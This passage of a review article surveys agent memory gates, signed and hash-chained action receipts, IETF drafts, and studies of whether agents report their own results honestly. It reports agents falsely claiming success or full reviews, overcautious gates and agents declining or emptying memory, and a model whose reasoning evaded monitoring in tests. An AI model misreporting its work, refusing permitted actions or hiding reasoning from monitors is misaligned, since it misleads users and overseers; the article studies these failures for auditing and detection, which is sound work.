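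A gate also makes errors of its own, in both directions. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, collected 400 notes that models had written from long conversations. In one, a woman who hoped to set up a sports academy had become a woman who was "actively building" it. For 391 of the notes, Liu and Zhao could settle whether the earlier conversation supported them, and 313 passed. Three models then acted as the gate under several sets of instructions. They admitted between 59% and 90% of the unsupported notes. (A gate that admits whatever a model repeats consistently can even favour falsehoods.)

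The gates rejected true notes partly because they were given too little evidence. Each note cited passages from the conversation, but nearly half the notes contained something those passages did not support. A search of the earlier conversation found the missing support in about 60% of these cases. When a model called Gemma was given only the cited passages, it kept 58% of the notes that were true but poorly cited. With the wider search it kept 96%, but the share of unsupported notes it kept also rose, from 67% to 77%.

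Asking for more thorough checks can make a gate reject supported notes. Liu and Zhao told the gate to confirm four additional details, all of them true, while keeping the supported notes and the evidence the same. Among the three models tested as gates, Gemma's admission rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6%, Llama's fell from 97.4% to 35.5%, and Qwen's barely changed. A developer who lengthens a gate's checklist to make it safer may therefore end up with an almost empty memory, and would have to test the particular model to find out.

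Losing a true note did as much harm as storing a distorted one. Liu and Zhao asked three models questions that they needed a particular note to answer. Removing the note raised the failure rate by 93 to 99.5 points, and distorting it raised the rate by 84 to 93 points. Large effects were to be expected because the questions were chosen to depend on the note, and a working agent could sometimes look up a missing fact or ask for it. Their notes also recorded facts about people, while most of the notes in the other experiments gave advice on how to do a task. The result still counts against the idea that a gate should reject a note whenever there is doubt about it, which is roughly the instruction given to EDV's reviewers.

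### Checking at the moment of use

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that nobody can decide from a note alone whether it needs checking. Their example is a customer's address that an agent stored sixty days ago. If the agent is about to send routine printed documents, checking the address is more trouble than a mistake would be. If it is about to send something valuable, it should confirm the address first. The note is the same in both cases, so they put the check just before the action, when the stakes are known.

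The agent can go ahead, check first or decline, and it should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the address is out of date. Declining causes a loss of 10 through delay and annoyance. Checking causes a loss of 1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time.

In 100 such shipments, 80 addresses are right and 20 are wrong. The check confirms 72 of the right ones and, by mistake, 2 of the wrong ones. It disputes the other 26. If a parcel sent to the wrong address costs 100, then:

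- Sending everything unchecked costs 20 × 100 = 2,000, or 20 per shipment.
- Declining every time costs 10 per shipment.
- Checking costs 100 for the checks, 200 for the two parcels that still go astray and 260 for declining the 26 disputed shipments. That makes 560, or 5.6 per shipment.

Checking is the cheapest choice here, but a different cost of error changes the answer:

| Cost of a wrong delivery | Go ahead | Check first | Decline | Best choice |
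|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 10 | Go ahead |
| 100 | 20 | 5.6 | 10 | Check first |
| 1,000 | 200 | 11 | 10 | Decline |

With these numbers, a check is worth paying for when an error costs between 20 and 320. If an error costs 5, the agent should send the parcel even if the check disputes the address, so the check can't change the decision. If an error costs 1,000, the agent should decline without checking, because even a confirmed address has a 2.7% chance of being wrong, which gives an expected cost of 27.

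Wang and colleagues built a gate on this principle and tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulation of everyday phone tasks, after making many of the stored facts out of date. An agent that always went ahead took a harmful action in 67% of cases. The gate let no harmful action through and did 34% less checking than a fixed policy with the same information. But it was so cautious that the agent carried out an approved action in only 44% of cases.

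A simpler version did less well in AppWorld, another set of simulated apps. It cut harmful actions from 19% of cases to 8%, but the agent completed only 28% of its tasks, compared with 35.5% when it checked nothing. The method also depends on someone realistically estimating how bad each kind of mistake is, and the simulations counted only the harms their designers had thought of.

Some designs even postpone writing the lesson. Jit-Mem, one of the alternatives that *Beyond Self-Reflection* discusses, stores the raw record of each run and writes advice from it only when a new task needs it. The record has to be kept until then, and the agent has to read it each time.

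How well a late check works depends on the kind of note. A fact such as an address can be true when the agent stores it and false two months later. No check before storage could catch that, but the agent can often look the fact up again easily. In the three-server example, "server C still has the old timeout" is such a note. It stops being true as soon as someone restarts C, and the agent can find out by checking C's settings. "The longer timeout reduces failures" is harder to check later, because once C has restarted, the agent can't compare C with the other two servers again unless somebody kept the measurements.

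## The case for signed receipts that outsiders can check

An admission gate runs inside the company that operates the agent. A customer who loses money through the agent's mistake can't see whether the gate ran or what it approved, and the company can edit the logs that would show it. Supporters of signed receipts therefore want records that someone who wasn't present and doesn't trust the company can check without its help.

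*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody will cancel. Any of the three agents could have made the mistake. To claim a refund, the user has to show which one did, but the evidence is in the logs of companies that may each prefer to blame another. A record that its operator can quietly edit is "evidence of intent, not evidence of fact", according to Sahu (2026) in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*.

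Honest operators benefit from checkable records too. If every company can rewrite its own log, an accurate log is no more convincing than a doctored one. The booking agency then can't clear itself, even when the airline's agent was at fault.

The techniques are much older than AI agents. In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking the timestamps of documents so that nobody could backdate one unnoticed. Later that decade Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey designed an audit log for computers that an intruder might take over. The intruder could write false entries after the takeover but could not change earlier ones undetected. Certificate Transparency (2013) brought the idea to the public web. Its open logs list the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so a company can discover a certificate wrongly issued in its name. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha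 and Siebenbrunner, 2026) applies this older work to agents and describes its cryptography as standard.

### A chain of three records

All these systems depend on a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint called a hash. The usual function, SHA-256, produces a 64-character hash. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

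In Sahu's format, a program that sits beside the agent and controls its tool calls does the signing. For each action, it takes these steps:

1. It writes the record in a fixed format. Two records can look identical to a reader but differ in their spacing or the order of their fields, which would give them different hashes.
2. It adds the hash of the previous record.
3. It signs the result with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature, but can't produce one.
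4. It hashes the finished record, including the signature, and puts that hash in the next record.

The operator can then deposit the latest hash with someone outside the company. Sahu leaves this last step optional because some sites that would use the format have no outside connection.

Suppose the agent in the three-server example had to restart all three servers by 14:00, and each restart produced a record. The hashes here are invented and shortened to four characters.

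| Record | Content | Previous hash | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A restarted at 13:52 | None | 7d1e |
| 2 | B restarted at 14:07 | 7d1e | b402 |
| 3 | C failed to restart at 14:09 | b402 | e95c |

Someone now changes B's time to 13:57, so that B appears to have met the deadline. The signature on record 2 no longer matches the record's content. The hash of record 2 also changes, say to 13fa, but record 3 still contains the old hash, b402, so a checker can see that the chain breaks there.

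To hide the change, the forger would have to re-sign record 2, put 13fa into record 3 and re-sign that too. An intruder who has copied the files but not the private key can't do this. The operator usually can, because its own software holds the key. Once the operator has re-signed everything, the chain passes every check, but the hash of record 3 is no longer e95c. Only someone who received e95c beforehand can detect this, so protecting the log from the operator takes a deposited hash as well as signatures.

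Deleting records from the end of the log is even easier. If the operator deletes record 3, nothing needs a new signature. Records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, and the customer sees two successful restarts and no sign of a failure. No later record exists to contain record 3's hash, e95c. The customer would notice the deletion if they held e95c or a signed statement that the log had three records. Sahu suggests that such a statement identify the chain and give the number of records and the latest hash.

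Bindschaedler and colleagues found the same weakness in a test. They edited or deleted events at ten positions in a 10,000-event log. A hash chain alone exposed the tampering at nine positions but missed it at the last event.

A checker also needs to get the public key from somewhere other than the log. Otherwise a forger could write a new chain, sign it with a new key and supply that key too. Even with the right key, a checker sees only the actions that the software recorded. As Sahu points out, the chain can support the claim that nobody has altered the log since it was written, but not that the log shows everything the agent did.

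### Finding one record among a million

Suppose a customer holds the latest hash and wants to check one record from last month. With a simple chain, they would need every record since then, including those about other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs.

For example, an operator might have four records with hashes h1, h2, h3 and h4. It hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, and h3 and h4 together to get h34. It then hashes h12 and h34 together to get a single hash for the whole set, called the root, and deposits the root outside its own systems.

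To prove that record 3 belongs to the set, the operator gives the customer record 3, h4 and h12. The customer hashes record 3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, then combines h12 with h34. If the result matches the deposited root, record 3 was in the set and nobody has changed it since. The customer never sees the other three records.

With four records, the proof takes two hashes. Each doubling of the number of records adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the proof takes about twenty hashes with a million records, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

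A transparency log uses trees of this kind. Someone other than the agent's operator runs it, accepts new entries without removing old ones, and returns a signed proof that an entry is in the log. The log's operator could still deceive customers by showing different versions of the log to different people. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, warns that registering a receipt does not by itself rule this out. Somebody has to keep checking that the versions agree.

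Bindschaedler and colleagues post their roots on a public blockchain instead. Their recorder builds a tree for each batch of 100 events, then hashes the tree's root together with the value it posted for the previous batch, so a missing batch can be detected. Only the resulting 32 bytes go on the blockchain. The recorder encrypts the details of each event with a separate key, so an operator can show an auditor three events without revealing the other 97 in the batch.

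Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds. Posting the batches for 100,000 events, with 100 events per batch, would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If the agent produces one event per second, an intruder has up to 100 seconds to change events before the next posting. Batches of ten would cut this to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23. The estimates combine measurements on a test network with assumed fees, and nearly all the events came from simulated agents.

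Few companies need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Two companies that already agree on an auditor may find a transparency log or a timestamping service cheaper and simpler. A blockchain is useful when parties such as the booking agency and the airline have never agreed on anyone to trust. It preserves only the posted hash, though, so the customer can't read the record if the operator loses or withholds it.

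### What an auditor needs from a log

A log that nobody has altered can still lack the facts an auditor needs. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe a company's agent that reads customer records and sends an email disclosing something it should have kept private. They argue that an auditor can reach a defensible verdict only if the record answers five questions:

- What did the agent do? An entry showing that it queried a database is of little use without the query and the data that came back.
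- In what circumstances did it act? The agent may have tried to send a different email, hit a block, changed the text and won a person's approval on the second attempt.
- Did the action comply with the rules?
- Who was responsible? One agent may have given the task to another, which then used a third party's software.
- Could anyone have changed the evidence?

Nian and colleagues allow three answers to the question about rules: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the record doesn't contain enough information to tell. Suppose a rule requires a person's approval before the agent emails customer data. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from it whether the agent followed the rule, even if it contains millions of entries. The company therefore has to use its rules to decide what to record before anything goes wrong.

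Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder has fields for most of this. The fields cover the proposed action, the rules that applied, any approval, the command that ran, its effects, the information and software behind the action, and the agent that delegated it. In one test, the researchers looked for the safety check that had examined a destructive command. A text search of ordinary logs returned 79 matches, only one of which was right, while a search by field returned only the right one.

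Nian and colleagues rank logs from 0 to 3 by how well they are protected against alteration. Level 0 has no protection, level 1 allows only additions, level 2 adds a hash chain and level 3 adds signatures. An operator with the signing key can still rewrite a signed log or cut off its end, but the scale has no level for a hash held outside the company.

Aegis is a program that checks each tool call before it runs and then writes a signed, chained record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, a small delay compared with the 1 to 30 seconds the model typically takes to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records usually identified the program that carried out an action but not the whole chain of people and agents behind it.

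Their evidence that current agents fall short is weaker. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 findings, 269 of them critical, but it checked for security weaknesses, such as tools that accept unchecked input from the model, and did not measure whether an auditor could reconstruct what the agents had done. Nian and colleagues built both the scanner and Aegis, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system.

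### The execution receipt

Morrow and Sogomonian start from a gap in existing security standards. A machine can already prove that it holds a valid key and runs the expected software, but this does not show that it carried out a particular command. They want an execution receipt to supply that evidence, and they require four properties of it:

- It belongs to one request, so nobody can present it as proof of a different action.
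- It contains the executing system's claim about the outcome.
- The executing system, or a component that others trust, signs it with a key tied to its proven identity.
- An outsider can check it without access to the system that produced it.

For server C, which received the new timeout but did not restart, a receipt might look like this:

| Field | Content for server C |
|---|---|
| Invocation identifier | A unique number for this request |
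| Invocation context | The agent that asked, whoever delegated the task to it, the new timeout, and the time of the request |
| Outcome claim | Status: failed. Detail: new value written, restart did not complete. Time of completion |
| Signer identity | A reference to the evidence that the signer is server C |
| Signature | Covers the fields above |
| Receipt time | When C produced the receipt |

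In this layout, the signature covers only the fields listed above it, so it doesn't cover the receipt's timestamp. A careful implementation would sign the timestamp too.

The person relying on the receipt checks it in four steps. They first check the signature against the signer's identity, then check that identity against recent evidence that the machine was in a trustworthy state. Next, they confirm that the identifier is unique and matches the request in question. Finally, they compare the claimed outcome with any outside evidence.

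The first three checks establish only that server C made this claim about this request. The final comparison tests whether the claim is true, and Morrow and Sogomonian accept that some sites will have no outside evidence to compare it with. In the example, the telemetry could supply that evidence, because C's failure rate stayed at 4.0%.

The receipt also doesn't compare the result with what the agent expected, so the reader has to. C's receipt doesn't include the prediction that failures would fall below 1.0%. Morrow and Sogomonian deliberately left this comparison out of the format and let each system describe its outcome in its own way. To learn from receipts, an agent would need its own record of the prediction and a way to read many different descriptions of failure.

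The main example is a factory network that has no outside connection and so can't reach a transparency log. The system can instead write its receipts to a local log, provided it can't change them afterwards. The checker must receive the public key by a separate route. Regular copies sent to an outside auditor can then replace a live connection.

### Nine proposals and no standard

Morrow and Sogomonian's text is an internet draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after six months unless its author posts a new version. Theirs has expired, but several competing drafts were still current in early December.

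Proposals for signed receipts differ first on who should write the record. In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), the user signs a statement of what the agent may do and publishes it to a log before the agent starts, so the operator can't widen the permission later. In *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026), the party that called a tool can add its own signature to the receipt. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the operator writes the record, but an independent custodian keeps the log.

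Kühlewind and Birkholz spread the recording across more parties. The user's software, the agent and the outside service each record their own part, and a shared identifier links the records. In the flight dispute, the airline's record of the order it received could then contradict the booking agency's record of the order it sent. This arrangement seems the most useful for disputes between companies, but it works only if every company involved adopts it.

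The drafts also differ in how they treat outside evidence. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes receipts that record decisions to allow or refuse an action and the evidence for them. A receipt might name a fund administrator as the source of a fact, but the receipt's signer could have typed that name itself. Farley therefore counts the evidence as independent only if the administrator has signed it with its own key. The reader must also get that key from somewhere other than the receipt and have reason to believe that the receipt's signer doesn't control it.

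Toraman separates three claims that people tend to treat as one: that a named person approved the action in advance, that the machine receiving the command reported success, and that the physical effect occurred. Any of them can be false while the others are true, and Toraman's basic receipt proves none of them. Schrock comes closest to verifying the outcome itself by having independent observers sign their measurements.

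Sahu's log format is designed to be easy to check. Most rival chained formats rebuild the previous record in a standard form before hashing it, so two programs that rebuild it slightly differently will compute different hashes. Sahu avoids this by hashing the previous record's line exactly as it stands. Commercial software for Apple computers already uses the format.

| Draft | What it mainly records | Expires |
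|---|---|---|
| Morrow and Sogomonian | The claimed outcome of an action | Lapsed 6 October 2026 |
| Nelson | The user's permission | 15 December 2026 |
| xkumakichi | A tool call | 21 December 2026 |
| Schrock | Predicted and observed effects | 29 January 2027 |
| Toraman | An action, in a form that a transparency log can register | 16 February 2027 |
| Sahu | An action and whether it succeeded | 17 February 2027 |
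| Farley | A decision to allow or refuse an action | 2 March 2027 |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Linked accounts from user, agent and service | 11 March 2027 |
| Emirdag | An action, in a custodian's log | April 2027 |

All nine are proposals by individuals, and none is a standard. The IETF's working group on transparency logs published a general architecture for digital supply chains as RFC 9943 in June 2026, and several of the drafts build on it. In late November, the group's document list, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, showed 39 related documents, many of them about agents, but the group had adopted none of the agent formats as its own work. In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed a separate working group for auditing agents. A developer who uses one of these formats now should expect to change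 it later.

### Catching invented tool results

Receipts can also help an agent's own user before any dispute arises. Models sometimes report the results of a search they never ran, or misquote the results of one they did. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* describes NabaOS, a system that checks each answer for such errors before the user reads it.

When the harness runs a tool, it writes a receipt with hashes of the input and output, the number of results and a few key facts, such as the senders of the emails it found. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier. In its answer, it labels each claim by type, such as a direct result, an inference or a statement from an outside source, and cites the receipt behind it. A program then compares the claims with the receipts. It finds a conflict if the model reports five emails when the search found three, and it finds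 no matching receipt if the model cites a search that never took place. The model can label "Alice seems worried about the deadline" as an inference, but not as a direct result, because the search didn't return that statement.

The test set contained 1,800 written answers in four languages. The experimenters inserted an error into two thirds of them, using six kinds of error in equal numbers.

| Error in the answer | Share detected |
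|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% |
| Source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The paper reports an overall detection rate of 91%, with false alarms on 4% of correct answers. The 91% does not match the paper's table, where the rates for six equally common types of error average about 87%. Either figure is well above that of the next-best method, a classifier trained to spot invented content, which caught 68% of errors and raised false alarms on 10% of correct answers. The check added about 12 milliseconds per answer, whereas zero-knowledge proofs, the alternative in the paper's title, can take minutes per query. These proofs show that a particular model produced an answer, but they cannot detect content that the model invented while running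 correctly.

The errors were artificial, and real ones may be harder to spot. The method also relies on the model to label its claims, which Claude models did about 92% of the time and open models about 85%. When the labels are missing, the system treats the whole answer as unsupported by evidence.

These receipts would not satisfy the customer with the wrong plane ticket. NabaOS uses the same secret key to sign and check receipts, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. The signature, as described in the paper, also doesn't cover the number of results or the key facts. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change a result count from three to five without invalidating the signature. A checker would catch the change only by going back to the tool's full output and comparing it with the signed hash. A public-key signature over every field, like those in most of the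 drafts, would fix both problems.

NabaOS compares the agent's answer with the tool's output and treats the output as correct. In the benchmark, 98.7% of the claims it rated "fully verified" were true, and most of the exceptions came from tools that had returned wrong data. In the three-server example, the restart command returned "success" for server C. An agent that reported a successful restart of C could cite a genuine receipt, and NabaOS would give the false report its highest rating.

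## Can an agent tell whether its own action worked?

The first view relies on agents judging their own results well. If they can, an outside check would add little. In *ReasoningBank*, the agent's own model judged 72.7% of the shopping runs correctly.

A single accuracy figure can hide the errors that matter most for learning. If an agent completes 80% of its tasks and always reports success, its reports are correct 80% of the time, but it stores every failure as a method that works. Measuring what agents report after they fail is more useful.

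### Claims checked against the database

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares what agents told customers with what the database contained. It uses 9,876 conversations from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Eight models handled airline, retail and telecom requests from a simulated customer, and a program scored each conversation by its final state.

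Advani sorted the agents' 1,730 failures by the wording of the last message. Phrases such as "has been processed" counted as a claim of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" counted as an admission of failure. People who read 200 of the messages agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time. By this method, the agents claimed success in 36% of the failures and admitted failure in 44%, and the rest were unclear.

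The 616 false successes make up only about 6% of all the conversations, so a manager who reads one report at random runs a modest risk of seeing a false success. The problem is more serious for an agent that learns from its own reports, because it would treat more than a third of its failures as successes.

GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The Qwen model reasons at length, but in these runs it mostly explained why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Agents falsely claimed success in nearly half of the airline and retail failures but only 3% of the telecom failures. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check the result, which may have kept the agents' reports accurate. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis because telecom was the only such domain and produced just 15 false successes.

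Advani also asked five models to judge a sample of the conversations. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also among the eight agents. The score was the chance that a judge would rate a random false success as more doubtful than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. No judge scored above 0.64 under any set of instructions. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agents never had, didn't help. Confident language tended to sway the judges, which rated a failure as more complete when the agent claimed success than when it reported the problem.

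A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If staff reviewed a tenth of the conversations, the classifier's selection would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge's selection. But half of the classifier's selection would be false alarms, and its score fell to about 0.69 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. The judges were all models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

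### Reports of work that was never done

A database can show whether a refund went through, but not whether an agent reviewed a set of documents properly, because a careless review and a careful one may leave the database in the same state. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) therefore compared each agent's report with the record of its tool calls.

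One study gave twelve models five review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. The files in each job fitted within every model's context, the text it can take in at once, and nothing in the setup blocked the work. An agent counted as having read a file if a tool had shown it even one line from that file that appeared nowhere else.

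Even so, the agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In their reports on those incomplete runs, they explicitly claimed a full review 53% of the time, didn't mention the gap 28% of the time, and admitted it only 20% of the time. Claude Opus 5 disclosed the gap most often, in 41% of its incomplete runs, and GPT-5.6 Luna least often, in 4%.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

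Telling the agents to divide the work among helper agents raised the number of complete reviews but did not make the remaining reports more honest. Across the six models in that experiment, agents did not disclose that the work was incomplete in between 83% and 100% of the reviews that were still unfinished.

These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs large and complicated because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined them by testing them on Claude Opus.

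Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports that agents had written for developers in real programming sessions and compared each with the record of the work before it. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the record or went further than the record allowed. Claims that went further than the record may still be true.

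To find out what goes wrong, they collected 339 claims that a developer had challenged and the agent had then withdrawn or corrected.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", although the agent had sent the finished code to the wrong branch of the project |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | 14 open to-do items, when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | One audio component blamed for a silence, with no test that singled it out |
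| Evidence from the wrong place or version | 8.3% | The new version "deployed and healthy", when the health result came from the old one |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two kinds. The collection leaves out every false claim that no developer noticed.

In many of these cases the agent had done real work. The agent that wrote "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but the branch it was asked to update had not changed. Another agent tested a rebuilt plugin against a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it froze as soon as the user tried it. A lesson drawn from either report would cite passing tests even though the task had failed.

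The developer needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out a false claim. The agent spent an average of 12.7 minutes on it, although half the cases took less than six minutes.

### Missing evidence or ignored evidence

An agent may misreport its work because it never saw the result, or because it saw the result and reported something else. In the first case it needs better ways to observe results, but more data won't help an agent that already has the evidence and ignores it.

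The agents in the review jobs had the evidence, because the record of their own tool calls included every file they had opened. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether agents can tell if their actions worked, using simulated robots. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, controlled robot arms in 30 tasks, such as lining up dominoes or inserting a graphics card. After every reply that moved an arm, the harness sent the agent new camera images. The agent had to decide when the task was finished, and a separate program determined whether it had succeeded.

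When Claude Code failed a task, it declared the task complete 82% of the time, and Codex did so 71% of the time. Bai and colleagues then gave a fresh copy of GPT-6 Astra the task instructions and the last images the agent had received, but none of the agent's history. This judge recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims of success and 81% of Codex's, and it accepted at least 95% of the true ones.

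Codex and the judge ran on the same model, which detected the failure when that was all it had to check but missed it at the end of its own run. In one case, Codex's final message mentioned that "one blue domino fell during handling" but still presented the chain as built. The judge, using the same images, pointed out that the fallen domino broke the chain.

The judge's results cover only 23 of the tasks. Bai and colleagues left out six where a final image doesn't show the outcome well, such as playing a tune, and one that neither agent had solved. The comparison also doesn't show whether the fresh context or the narrower question mattered more. The agents made most of their false claims without looking at the scene again (70% for Claude Code and 92% for Codex).

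In other cases, the agent could check the result with one more step but doesn't. For *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) built working copies of shopping, email and other sites, then introduced faults. One kind of fault intercepted the agent's request and returned a false success message, while nothing changed on the server. The agent could always discover this by reloading the relevant page.

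Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to an online shop. It submitted the return and received the forged reply. At its fifth step, it declared the task finished without opening the order to check its status. It completed the same task on the normal site. The forged reply was a deliberate version of the "success" that the restart command returned for server C.

Six agents received forged replies in 504 runs and failed 70% of those runs. Some of these failures had other causes, since the same agents failed about 44% of all tasks on the unmodified sites. In 75% of the classified failures across all types of fault, the agent declared the run finished while a required change was missing. The faults affected people less, lowering their first-attempt success rate by 10 percentage points on a subset of 140 tasks, compared with an average of about 23 points for the agents on the full set. The agents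 used models from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer models may check their results more often.

Checking each step as it happens is not enough either, because an agent can pick up and put down every domino successfully and still leave a gap that stops the chain. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks of whether a robot had grasped or placed an object, and the checks agreed with human labels 89% of the time. When the agent received these results, the share of failed runs that it declared complete fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%, and it solved no more tasks than before.

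### What a check has to look at in operations

*SRE-Marathon*, a test by Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), sets a strict rule for when a repair has worked. It puts an agent in charge of a live application and injects about sixty faults in an hour, many of them overlapping. Each fault has a symptom check, which detects whether its effects are visible. The agent gets credit for a repair only if it acted on an affected service, the symptom then cleared, and the symptom stayed clear until the test removed the fault. If the symptom never appeared, the faulty code or setting must be shown to be correct.

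Tian and colleagues illustrate the rule with four faults:

| What happened | Repaired? |
|---|---|
| The agent rolled back the faulty service. The symptom cleared and stayed clear. | Yes |
| The agent restarted the service. The symptom cleared, then came back. | No |
| The symptom cleared only when the test removed the fault. | No |
| The symptom never appeared, and nothing confirmed that the cause had been corrected. | No |

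An agent that checked only once could report success in all four cases, depending on when it checked. The second case is common because a restart often hides a fault for a while. In the third, the agent would wrongly attribute the recovery to its own action and might store that useless action as a fix.

The timing of the check also matters. In one run, an agent rolled back a service three minutes after the fault began, and the symptom check had recovered within five minutes of the rollback. Checking immediately after the rollback could have led the agent to undo a correct repair. The symptom then stayed clear for only about two minutes before the test removed the fault, so even this rule can't show that a repair would last a day.

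Repairs of this standard were rare. None of the ten methods tested repaired more than 2.4% of the faults on average while the faults were active. Some interventions made things worse, and one method left users with about 50% more failed or slow requests than they would have had with no agent. Tian and colleagues could measure this because they ran the same faults again without an agent. A company can't rerun a live fault this way, so it needs some other comparison, such as a server that did not receive the change.

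A service can also recover while part of the job is still unfinished. *InfraBench*, by Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), includes a task based on a real incident at a university computing centre. The centre used Pelican, a system that research sites use to share data. After staff rebuilt one server, its new identity no longer matched the one in the central registry, and users could not get their data. The benchmark applies 15 checks to the repair, which distinguish three ways agents fell short.

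Some agents stopped once they saw that the registry listed the server as "approved". They did not compare the keys, and the registry still held the old one. Others corrected the key but made a neighbouring server unreachable, so users still couldn't retrieve anything. The best attempts restored the service completely and passed 14 of the 15 checks, but left the open-incident marker in place. Only one of 54 attempts removed it. An agent that tested only whether data flowed again would have caught the first two failures but missed the leftover marker.

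The same gap appeared across the benchmark's twelve tasks, which Gao and colleagues gave to 18 combinations of model and harness. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, for instance through a restart, and 38.9% of those on cleaning up afterwards. Only two tasks had cleanup checks, so the last figure is weak evidence about agents in general. The agents did not receive the list of checks, and a person new to the centre might have overlooked the marker too.

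Inspection can itself cause damage. In one task, the agent had to recover a database from its log of recent changes, but opening the database to inspect it could make the software discard that log. In 13 of the 18 combinations, the agent made this kind of mistake in at least one attempt. An agent should copy such files before examining them.

An adequate check of the three servers would continue through a busy period, because the original fault appeared when the database was slow. It would also cover other services that use the database, since longer waits might affect them.

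### What developers ask of their models

Developers ask their models to report honestly. In its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them not to mislead users by stating something false or by deliberately leaving out information that would change the user's understanding. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is and what mistakes it made. Both documents therefore apply to an agent that skips half the files and doesn't mention it.

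When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it gave a practical reason for the rule, which is that people who delegate work need truthful progress reports. The company wrote that the new model showed much less deceptive behaviour and made fewer misleading claims about its own abilities. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol, although that count covers much more than false reports.

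OpenAI found the written reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. The company attributes this to Astra's greater control over its written reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. On complex tasks, Astra still appears to have trouble hiding the reasoning it needs.

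Training for honesty has not solved the problem so far. After its o3 model made false claims, OpenAI began training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that the GPT-5.6 models came after that change and still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews. An honest agent can also report something false because it has been misled itself, as with the forged reply from the shop.

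### Separate judges and better instructions

The best evidence that a model can check an agent's report comes from Yang and colleagues. They gave GPT-6 Astra each coding report with the record of the work and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It caught 60% of them. They then told it what to look for, based on the kinds of error they had found in the withdrawn claims. The model now picked out each checkable claim, compared it with the record and cited its evidence. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

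This is far better than the judges did in Advani's test. Newer models probably explain part of the difference, but the instructions also matter, since they raised the detection rate by 27 points with the same model. The comparison is rough because Advani asked whether a whole task had succeeded, while Yang and colleagues asked whether the record supported each claim, which is easier to answer from a record.

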